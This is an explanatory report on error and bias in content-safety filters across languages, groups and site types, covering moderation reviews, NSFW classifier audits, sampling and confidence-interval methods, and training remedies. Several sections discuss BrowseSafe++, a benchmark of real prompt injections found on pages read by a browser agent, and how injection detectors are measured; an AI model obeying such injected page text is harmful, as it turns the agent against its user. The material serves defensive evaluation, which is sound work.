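In September 2021, Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organisation that advises companies on human rights, to examine the escalation in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, and analysed moderation cases in both languages, including decisions made by people and by software. It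 finished in April 2022. Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025) describes the work as a rapid review rather than a full assessment of the company's effect on human rights.

IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, summarises the main finding as too much enforcement against Arabic content compared with Hebrew, and too little against harmful Hebrew content. BSR attributed the weak enforcement in Hebrew largely to "the lack of a Hebrew classifier". Arabic speakers therefore had more of their posts wrongly removed, while people attacked in Hebrew got less protection. A missing rule can also leave people unprotected, as with the caste abuse that Tamil speakers described to Elswah and colleagues.

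According to Lawfare, BSR found that some of the restrictions on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users came from errors and others from Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. A better classifier would reduce the errors, but it would still enforce Meta's reading of counterterrorism law. Meta points out in *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* that BSR also praised parts of its response, such as a special operations centre staffed with native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, said it was studying six, and declined one.

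Meta has since changed the balance between the two errors everywhere. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and that it would wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The change should reduce wrongful removals, but it leaves more abuse online until somebody reports it. This may help communities whose harmless posts the filters often removed, but harm people whose reports get little attention.

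### Readers behind school and library filters

When a school or library blocks a harmless page, readers may never find out what was on it. The classic study, done in 2002 for the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research organisation, tested whether filters designed to block pornography also blocked health information.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
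| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The filters' strictest setting blocked only slightly more pornography than the loosest but about 17 times as many health sites. Even on the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "condoms" or "gay". An average for all health sites therefore greatly understated how often the filters blocked teenagers with questions about sex.

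Those filters are long out of date, but similar complaints continue. In 2024 the American news organisation The Markup examined records from school districts and reported that filters had blocked sex education, LGBTQ+ resources and suicide-prevention sites. Such records show what a filter blocked, but they don't give an error rate, partly because some blocks result from the categories a district chose rather than from a wrong label.

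### Pictures of women

Filters for sexual images wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (NSFW means "not safe for work"), tested three classifiers that developers have used to clean image collections or check AI-generated pictures. They ran the classifiers on two image sets they treated as harmless, one gathered automatically from the web and the other MSCOCO, which shows common objects and everyday scenes. The table shows the classifiers' false-positive rates.

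| Classifier | Women, web images | Men, web images | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Differences in clothing or pose between the pictures of women and men could explain part of the gap, particularly in the web images, but probably not all of it, because the classifiers often reacted to women's faces. In one picture, the CLIP-classifier focused on a woman's face although a man beside her was showing much more skin.

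CLIP-distance, the safety checker in one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, had almost no gap on MSCOCO, though it made other mistakes, such as flagging sausages and doughnuts. The size of the gap therefore depends on the classifier, and an operator can reduce it by choosing a different one.

The results for other groups are less certain. All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but the images showed about eight times as many light-skinned people. On age, Leu and colleagues write that the CLIP-classifier flagged children most, but their figures are 1.2% for children and 12.3% for people aged 15 to 29. They did not measure how much pornography the classifiers missed, partly because collecting it raises ethical problems. A classifier with few false alarms in the table could therefore be missing more pornography.

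### Articles that advertisers avoid

A site's owner can lose visitors or advertising because of a wrong label, and the lost visitors are hard to count. Immich's developers got their domain cleared within a day or two, but Google then flagged it again. Nobody has published typical correction times for small sites.

Advertising is easier to study because some news sites' code reveals the labels that brand-safety services assign to pages. These services rate web pages so that advertisers can avoid subjects such as violence or drugs. Some advertisers won't bid for space on a page labeled "unsafe".

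Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected ratings of 3,219 articles from 51 popular English-language news domains. Of these articles, 44% had been rated unsafe by at least one of three services. The figure was 52% for domains that cover general or breaking news and 33% for those with a specialist subject such as business. Reporting on wars and crime therefore puts a publisher at a disadvantage even when the articles are accurate and responsible.

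The services also disagreed with each other. Integral Ad Science rated 54% of its articles unsafe, DoubleVerify 35% and Oracle 22%, although each rated a different set. They disagreed on 42% of the 89 articles that all three had rated, all from Forbes, partly because they look for different things. Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if Integral Ad Science had flagged it in any of 29 categories, while Oracle has only ten.

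The services' different categories can't explain all of their disagreement. Even within the categories they share, they disagreed in 63% of the cases where at least one had flagged the article. For hate speech, Oracle and Integral Ad Science disagreed in 27 of 31 cases. Some labels were plainly wrong. Integral Ad Science rated an article about Samsung phones as high risk for drugs, and Oracle labelled a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime.

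A 2020 industry report by CHEQ estimated that overcautious keyword blocking had cost American news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. That estimate predates the current AI-based services, and Smith and colleagues did not measure lost income or include small sites, where the problem could be worse. A publisher can see its ratings if it connects a brand-safety service to its advertising software. Advertisers can use the ratings even if it doesn't, so the owner of a small site may earn less without learning why.

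### Whether the differences are unfair

Some groups may break the rules more often than others, in which case even a fair filter would flag them more often. Unequal flag rates alone therefore do not show that a filter is biased. This objection applies to the comparison of tweets that nobody had labelled for offensiveness, and to any claim about a country based only on the number of removals.

False-positive rates are better evidence because they count only harmless items. They can still differ between groups for reasons other than bias, since one group's harmless posts may include more borderline cases, such as jokes that most readers would have to read twice. Hartmann and colleagues therefore added a test that changes only the group. In sentences that mentioned a minority, they replaced the word for that group with the word for the corresponding majority and compared the scores.

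Most words for minority groups raised the score. The effect was strongest for words for LGBTQ+ people, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24. Words for Latino people often lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. Differences in how groups behave can't explain these results, because the sentences were otherwise identical. Resende and colleagues' pairs, such as "forget" and "fuhgit", similarly isolate the effect of spelling, although there are only a few examples. Classifiers therefore do penalise certain words and spellings, but how often this leads to a wrongful removal on a real platform is unknown.

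A filter with equal false-positive rates in two groups can still be unfair by another measure, the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter flags 2% of harmless posts and catches 80% of abuse in two groups of 1,000 posts each. If 100 posts in the first group are abusive, the filter flags 80 of them and 18 harmless ones, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If only ten posts in the second group are abusive, it flags eight of them and about 20 harmless ones, so 71% of its flags are wrong. A platform could equalise the share of wrong flags instead, but then the false-positive rates or the share of abuse caught would differ, so it has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

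The other main objection is that people disagree about what counts as harmful. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, two annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. But if annotators are too quick to call AAE offensive, the measured gap is probably too small, because when the classifier repeats their mistake on a harmless AAE tweet, its flag counts as correct.

Disagreement among people undermines some comparisons between languages. In the French part of Sabadin and colleagues' test, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful, so a guard that flagged those cases may not have been wrong. But disagreement can't account for the large gap between people and the systems in Hindi. The annotators' balanced accuracy there was 0.92, while the best of the five systems scored 0.64 at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance,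 and both larger guards scored 0.54.

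## How to measure a filter where examples are scarce

The average that a tester chooses can decide which of two filters looks better. Imagine a web where popular sites make up 1% of all sites and receive 95% of all visits. (These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.)

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on popular sites | 1% | 2% |
| Error on all other sites | 20% | 5% |
| Average error by visit | 1.95% | 2.15% |
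| Average error by site | 19.8% | 5.0% |

For filter A, the average by visit is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, and the average by site is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 20% = 19.8%. The first figure is how often a user can expect the filter to be wrong about the pages they open, and the second is how likely a site owner can expect it to be wrong about their site. An office that wants few interruptions would choose filter A, and an association of small businesses would recommend filter B. A crawl filter handles each page once, however many people visit it, so its testers should weight by page rather than by visit or site.

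Testers who use whatever labelled pages they have are still weighting the test set, because each kind of site counts in proportion to how many of its pages someone has already labelled.

### Holding out whole websites

A domain-disjoint split stops a filter from scoring well just by remembering websites, as the Sophos models did on the ordinary test. Vörös and colleagues also allowed at most five addresses per domain in the domain-disjoint set they used for tuning, so that no large site could dominate it.

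Testers who split data into training and test sets by website have to decide what counts as one website. If each Blogspot blog counts separately, a model can be tested on the same Blogspot page design it learned in training. If all of Blogspot counts as one site, a huge number of unrelated blogs end up in the same set.

Accuracy can also fall on unseen sites either because the sites are unfamiliar or because they are harder to classify. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, shows how to separate these causes. In one of the datasets, a model trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields was 77% accurate on other photographs from the same places but 51% accurate on photographs of fields in North America and Australia. However, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder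 for any model to find.

The researchers therefore moved half of the test photographs into the training set, took out the same number of European ones, and tested on the other half. A model trained on this mixture got 63%, and the original model got 50% on the same photographs. The gap shrank from 26 points to 14, so much of the original gap probably came from harder pictures. (The 14 may be slightly too low, because the second model had to learn both kinds of field at once.)

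The Sophos test has no such control. Obscure sites may have less informative addresses than popular ones, so the filter might have been less accurate on them even if its training data had included plenty of them. A tester could check by training one filter on popular sites and another on a mix of popular and obscure ones, then testing both on a separate set of obscure sites. WILDS can't show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them.

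Attacks, like sites, can be new to a filter. Chen and colleagues sorted the real prompt injections in BrowseSafe++ by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Each injection is dated, so testers can train a detector on earlier ones and test it on later ones.

### Sampling by popularity and language

A random sample of 1,000 sites from the invented web above would include about ten popular ones, and a random sample of 1,000 visits would include about 50 to other sites. Either way, one group is too small to measure well. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. For a safety filter, a stratum could be a popularity band within one language, such as ranks 1,001 to 10,000. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which discusses audits of platforms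 under the European Union's Digital Services Act, notes that auditors can then sample each group differently, for example to examine a particular risk or type of content.

The combined sample no longer resembles the population, so each item has to count for the number of items it represents. Testers do this by dividing by the probability that the item had of being in the sample:

estimated error rate = Σ (eᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / πᵢ)

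Here eᵢ is 1 if the filter is wrong about site i and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the probability that site i enters the sample.

Suppose the invented web has a million sites, and a tester draws 500 of the 10,000 popular ones and 500 of the 990,000 others. Each popular site in the sample had a probability of 500/10,000 and represents 20 sites. Each of the others represents 1,980. If filter A is wrong about 5 of the popular sites and 100 of the others, its raw error rate is 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5%, which answers nobody's question. The weighted rate is (5 × 20 + 100 × 1,980) ÷ 1,000,000, or 19.8%. The tester can also multiply each group's error rate by its share of visits and get 1.95%, so one labelled sample supplies both averages. (This assumes that, within each group, errors don't depend on how busy a site is.)

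*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this design on Twitter. For each of eight languages and each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English, the researchers drew 20,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet in the samples. Each tweet in the Kenyan sample represents about ten of the roughly 193,000 posted there that day, while each tweet in the English sample represents about 2,550 of roughly 51 million. The researchers had no data on views, so they could not calculate how much hate people saw, which they consider the more relevant measure of harm.

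A labelling mistake matters more when the item has a large weight. In the invented example, one wrong label on an unpopular site changes the estimate as much as 99 wrong labels on popular ones. The problem grows when a model picks the items most likely to be harmful and gives everything else a tiny chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes one platform's system of this kind, which uses a language model to label the sample. The system produces daily estimates with margins of error, and its developers also analysed how much labelling errors would change the results.

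### The worst-served group

Worst-group accuracy reveals when a filter fails on one small group, which any weighted average can hide. Testers divide the test set into groups, calculate the share of correct labels in each, and report the lowest.

CivilComments, one of the WILDS datasets, contains about 450,000 reader comments on online articles. Crowdworkers labelled each comment as toxic or not and noted whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Koh and colleagues divided the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which makes 16 overlapping groups. No article has comments in both the training set and the test set.

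Splitting the groups by label can reveal opposite errors that accuracy alone can hide. A classifier could be 80% accurate for each of two identities, but its errors could mostly be flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

A classifier with standard training had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. It did badly on toxic comments in general, because they are a minority of the data. Adjusting the training to balance errors on toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.1% and lowered average accuracy to 90.2%. The table shows how the adjusted classifier did on four identities.

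| Identity mentioned | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The filter that Koh and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention Black people. Some of the difference may arise because the comments about Black people are harder to classify or because people disagree more about how to label them, but the researchers did not have enough comments on each identity to find out.

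Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody thought to list. It also exaggerates failure when groups are small, because the lowest of many uncertain figures is often low partly by chance. Across five training runs, the standard classifier's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for its worst-group accuracy.

With thousands of websites, the lowest accuracy on any single site is nearly useless as a measure, because a site with only one test page scores 0% if the filter misclassifies that page. A percentile is better. Koh and colleagues used one for a dataset of Amazon reviews, treating each reviewer as a group. They ranked reviewers by how accurately the model predicted their star ratings and reported the accuracy at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%.

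### Thirteen Bengali pages

Of the 9,175 attacked pages in the BrowseSafe++ test set, 7,206 are in English, 13 in Bengali and one in Swahili. (Pages in several languages count under each.) Chen and colleagues report no scores by language, and a score for Bengali or Swahili would have meant little with so few pages.

Suppose a detector catches all 13 attacks on Bengali pages. Its measured recall is 100%, but a detector that catches only three-quarters of such attacks would also catch all 13 about 2.4% of the time. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. When a detector catches all n attacks, the lower end of the exact interval is 0.025^(1/n), the recall at which a perfect result would happen 2.5% of the time.

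| Attacks in the test, all caught | True recall could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 13 | 75% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

The same applies to false positives. If the detector flags none of the harmless versions of these 13 pages, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 25%.

The textbook approximation for margins of error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails here. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and 13 successes out of 13 have no variation, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations of 80,000 test sets with between 3 and 100 items. In small sets, intervals from this approximation contained the true value too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian one were reliable at every size. For 13 out of 13, the Wilson interval starts at 77%, close to the exact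 figure.

Combining languages gives a larger sample but changes what the score measures. Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and seven other Indian languages together have 113 entries in the test set, but 82 of those are Hindi, so a combined score would mostly measure how well the filter handles Hindi.

Collecting more data is hard when harm is rare. Annotators found 31 hateful tweets among the 20,000 Kenyan tweets in HateDay. Measuring recall to within five percentage points can take about 385 harmful examples. At the same rate, the annotators would have had to label about 250,000 tweets to find that many, more than people in Kenya posted on the day the dataset covers. The false-positive rate for Kenya is easy to measure because harmless tweets are plentiful, but Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their results on hate are uncertain.

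### Attacks that never reach the test set

Reweighting can correct for examples that were unlikely to be selected, but not for examples that had no chance of being selected. The real attacks in BrowseSafe++ come from pages that Perplexity's browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues took all the pages that an existing classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. An attack that both methods missed could not enter the benchmark, so recall on these pages covers only attacks that Perplexity's tools could already find.

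Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and the page stayed in if at least four of the six votes were yes. This removed false alarms, but it also removed any attack subtle enough to fool most of the models. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters and later one of the models tested. If it voted no both times on a real attack, the page stayed in only if the other two models voted yes every time, so GPT-5.5's measured recall is probably a little too high.

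The benchmark contains no injections in Bengali or Swahili. Attackers may not use these languages, or the classifier and the text patterns may not recognise attacks in them, and the benchmark doesn't show which.

Outsiders who study a platform face the same problem, because the platform has usually removed some harmful posts before they collect their sample. *Doing Audits Right?* notes that a sample collected afterwards contains only what is still public. Tonneau and colleagues largely avoided this, since their tweets came from a collection that had saved each one about ten minutes after it was posted.

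A sample can also be narrowed before anyone looks for harm. Iordanou, Smaragdakis and Laoutaris (2019), in *Who's Tracking Sensitive Domains?*, trained a classifier to find sites about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. They ran it on Alexa's 20,000 most popular sites but kept only the 7,115 that were in English and had enough text. This was reasonable for finding out which companies track visitors to such sites, but their accuracy figures don't cover the other 64% of the list or any site ranked below 20,000.

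In a subset of 1,000 sites, the classifier flagged 186 as sensitive, and the researchers confirmed 134 of them by hand. With a stricter threshold, over 90% of its flags were correct and it still found more than 70% of the 134 confirmed sites. This calculation leaves out any sensitive sites that the classifier missed at the looser threshold, so its true recall could be lower.

Testers can estimate how much harmful content a filter misses by labelling a random sample of the pages it did not flag, which gives every missed page some chance of being counted. But they will spend most of their time reading harmless pages.

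### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a hypothetical filter that checks 100,000 items, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
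|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in BrowseSafe++) | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.7% (average share of hateful tweets in HateDay) | 630 | 993 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The filter is equally good in every row. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. To show a rate that low, a tester needs about 4,100 harmless examples with no false positives. Showing it for ten languages takes that many examples in each language.

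The real pages in BrowseSafe++ are an example of a low base rate. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 1,092,957 candidate pages, and the voting models confirmed an injection on 5.3% of them. Some candidates came from the text patterns, but even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, the models would have judged at most about 11% of its flags correct.

Base rates also distort comparisons between places. About 1.7% of Indian tweets in HateDay were hateful, compared with 0.2% of Kenyan ones. The invented filter would have a precision of 61% in India and 15% in Kenya, even with the same error rates in both countries. F1 is distorted too, because it depends on precision.

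HateDay's main result compares public hate-speech detectors on three kinds of data, using average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. The detectors averaged 87.2% on short test cases written to check specific skills, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. A detector that guesses at random would score roughly the base rate, which is below 1% for the tweets and much higher for most academic datasets. The fall from 40% to 9.4% therefore reflects both weaker detection and rarer hate, and the same goes for the best scores in India (42.9%) and Kenya (9.1%).

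The low figure still describes what a moderator would face. On average, about a third of a detector's 50 highest-scoring tweets were insults or swearing without any hate. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, people would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. Reviewing 1% would have caught only 20–40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries.

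### What a filter's report should contain

The word "accuracy" is not enough, since a filter that never flags anything can score high when harm is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tries to turn the word into something that platforms can measure. For a filter that will meet unfamiliar sites and languages, a useful report needs at least the following:

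- where the test examples came from, including any filter that selected them
- how many harmful and harmless examples there are in each language and type of site
- recall and false-positive rate for each of these groups at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals
- results on websites that were not in the training data
- the weighting behind every average, and the result for the worst group that is large enough to measure
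- precision at a realistic base rate

The BrowseSafe++ paper is more open than most, but it meets only part of this list.

| Item | In the BrowseSafe++ paper |
|---|---|
| Source of the examples | Yes, step by step |
| Number of examples per group | Yes, for every language and 12 types of site |
| Both error rates per group | By page view, but not by language or type of site |
| Confidence intervals | No |
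| Unseen websites | No |
| Weighting and worst group | Every page counts equally, with no worst group |
| Realistic base rate | No, half of the test pages contain an attack |

Readers can calculate the last item themselves. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, about 7% of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would be correct, given its error rates on HTML pages. Chen and colleagues measure how false alarms affect users, which few reports include. When the detector screened pages for an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

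HaloGuard's developers reported both error rates for six groups of languages, which this paper does not. The groups are still broad, so the high false-positive rate for Indic languages doesn't show whether Bengali speakers fare better or worse than Hindi speakers.

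## Which remedies narrow the gap, and at what cost

### Labels from a larger model

A large language model can label rare sites much faster than analysts can. Vörös and colleagues fine-tuned T5, which has 770 million parameters, on 10,000 addresses with known categories. They then used it to label ten million addresses that the security vendor's lists didn't cover, and trained smaller models on those labels. One of these, BERTiny, has about 4 million parameters, and its accuracy on unseen domains rose from 37.5% to 46.2%.

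The team also mixed T5's labels with the original ones, keeping the total at ten million. The table shows BERTiny's results. Average recall weights all 30 categories equally, so weapons counts as much as business.

| Share of examples labelled by T5 | Accuracy, unseen domains | Average recall, unseen domains | Accuracy, domains may overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 23.0% | 98.7% |
| 25% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 97.1% |
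| 50% | 45.6% | 29.3% | 98.0% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 27.9% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 46.2% | 29.9% | 60.8% |

Training only on T5's labels made the model much worse on familiar domains, because the training examples no longer included sites such as google.com. This drop hardly matters if a list handles those sites first. An operator without a list can use the 25% mix, which keeps nearly all of the benefit and loses less than two points on familiar domains.

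T5 scored 46.3% on unseen domains, and its students scored close to that. The students are trained only on T5's answers, not on the correct categories, so they learn to repeat its consistent mistakes. If T5 tends to label games with religious names as religious sites, its students will too. Random mistakes do less damage because they partly cancel out over millions of examples, which may be how a larger student, BERT, reached 46.8%.

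A better teacher, especially one that could open the pages, would raise this limit. But a student that receives only the address would still have little information about a site with a name like lxf.cz.

Choosing a teacher model also means trading accuracy against recall. The team picked the version of T5 with the highest accuracy, a measure that favours common categories. A version fine-tuned on a smaller sample was only 37.9% accurate but had a higher average recall, 38.2% compared with 33.2%. A school that mainly wants to catch gambling and weapons sites might prefer that version.

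This requires only modest computation. T5 has to process the ten million addresses only once, and the small model that then runs in the firewall has 1/175 as many parameters as T5.

### Examples from native speakers

A developer can pay native speakers to write the kind of text people in their community would write and to judge whether it is harmful. Alternatively, the developer can collect real posts and have a model label them.

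The first few hundred labels in the target language help most. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained hate speech classifiers on labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. An Italian model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, was 0.40 with 20 labelled tweets, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000. Starting with a multilingual model already trained on 20,000 English posts raised the score with 20 Italian tweets to between 0.63 and 0.66, but made little difference once there were a few hundred Italian tweets.

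More labels from a single source can also make a filter worse elsewhere. As the number of labelled Arabic tweets rose from 20 to 2,000, one model's score on similar tweets improved from 0.52 to 0.70. Its score on a separate set of test cases fell from 0.60 to 0.31 because it had almost stopped flagging anything. Only 22.5% of the tweets in the Arabic collection were hateful, which may have biased the model against flagging hate.

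The number of labels needed depends on the task. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, trained simple classifiers without pretraining. In the median African language, about 400 labels were enough to sort news by topic 90% as well as with all the available data. They estimate that one person could label 500 articles in a working day. Sorting tweets by sentiment took thousands of labels, and detecting hate speech is probably closer to sentiment than to news topics, since both depend on tone and slang.

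Adding data from other languages in the collection raised macro-F1 for news by 0.20 with 25 local labels, but by almost nothing with 800. With no local labels, a model trained on one other language was usually little better than guessing the most common category. Pretrained models such as XLM-R transfer much more, so these results don't refute approaches like Bansal and Mishra's language clusters.

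#### Native text compared with translations

*Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues, 2024) compares 3,000 Ukrainian tweets labelled by crowdworkers with 24,616 comments translated from English. The table shows the F1 scores of the same model trained on each.

| Training data | Translated test | Crowdsourced test | Tweets sorted by a list of swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
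| Translated comments | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Crowdsourced tweets | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The crowdsourced data did much better on Ukrainian tweets despite being an eighth of the size. Its score of 0.99 overstates how well it works, because the training and test tweets came from the same collection and toxicity here mainly meant swearing. The model trained on translations performed more consistently across the three tests, and Dementieva and colleagues recommend translation as a reasonable starting point.

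Some toxic comments may have lost their toxicity when translated into Ukrainian. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes translating each example back into English and checking whether an English guard still gives it the same safety label. This could catch a request about hot-wiring a car that was mistranslated as one about warming it up.

#### What the same money buys

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) came closest to an equal-cost test on harmful content. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from either German-speaking crowdworkers or GPT-5.2. All the comments were real, so only the source of the labels differed. The table shows macro-F1 for two of the four classifiers.

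| Labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 from people, chosen as the most informative | $44 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

On three of the four classifiers, including ModernGBERT, $28 worth of GPT-5.2 labels beat $316 worth of human ones. The exception was german-bert.

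GPT-5.2 worked best when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. It labelled 30% of the comments hostile when asked a single question and 22% when asked two. Even with two questions, it flagged far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. The researchers still needed people to label the test set to find these errors.

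GPT-5.2 handles German well, so the result is weak evidence about Quechua or Sheng, where native speakers may have knowledge that the model lacks.

Cost comparisons outside safety filtering also favour synthetic data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal spending on human and synthetic judgments of which of two AI answers was better. Synthetic data gave good results for $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times larger, and never matched it on summarising.

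*Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* (2024) reports that synthetic sentences that mix languages cost $38, while a human-labelled set a fifth of the size cost about $1,495. Adding the synthetic sentences to existing data improved performance by 9.3%, compared with 7.5% for the human-labelled ones. It took more synthetic sentences than human-labelled ones to get the same improvement.

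Adding synthetic data may help only up to a point. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic examples in 11 languages on tasks such as sorting texts by topic. Small amounts worked about as well as human-labelled examples, but the benefit soon levelled off because the synthetic examples were less varied.

#### Synthetic examples with local content

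Synthetic data can be written for a region instead of translated from American examples. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had language models write prompts about Southeast Asian food, festivals, politics and customs, in the voices of people from each country. This produced about 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers, paid $18 an hour, then checked 100 examples each and judged about 8% to be poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, one of the languages where synthetic data is most needed.

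On prompts about local taboos in the region's languages, the 8-billion-parameter version of SEA-Guard scored 0.59, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard and 0.41 for PolyGuard at similar sizes. ShieldGemma, a general guard with over three times as many parameters, also scored 0.59. Training on local data may have made up for SEA-Guard's smaller size, although SEA-Guard also started from a model adapted to the region. SEA-Guard's developers designed the test, so it may favour their guard. They found that adding general safety data made their guards worse on local topics.

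None of these studies compares native and translated examples of harm at equal cost in a low-resource language. The results suggest using models to produce most of the training data and paying native speakers to write the test and supply a few hundred examples of harms that the models miss.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a filter can improve by getting better in English and worse in Tamil. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error of the worst-served group instead. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, describe the method, which comes down to choosing the classifier f that minimises

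max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, the sum runs over those examples, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. In practice, the method raises the weight of groups with high loss, so their examples count for more in the next step.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a filter's examples are in English, with an average loss of 0.20, and 10% are in Tamil, with an average loss of 0.80. The overall average is 0.26. A change that lowers the English loss to 0.15 but raises the Tamil loss to 0.90 brings the overall average down to 0.225. This counts as an improvement in ordinary training but not in group DRO, because the loss for Tamil, the worst group, has risen.

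Simpler methods can perform equally well. Idrissi and colleagues compared several on the CivilComments dataset, grouping comments by both their toxicity and the identities they mention.

| Training method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 61.3% |
| Sample toxic and non-toxic comments equally | No | 67.5% |
| Sample every group equally | Yes | 72.0% |
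| Discard examples until groups are the same size | Yes | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |

The last three differ by about as much as one training run differs from another. But Group DRO clearly won on one of the other three datasets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Discarding examples was the fastest method, but if the smallest group has 13 examples, it leaves only 13 in every other group too.

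All of these methods need some group labels, at least in the validation data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points on average across the four datasets. For safety filters, software can identify a page's language or a site's popularity rank at almost no cost, although it makes mistakes in small languages. People usually have to label dialects and mentions of identity.

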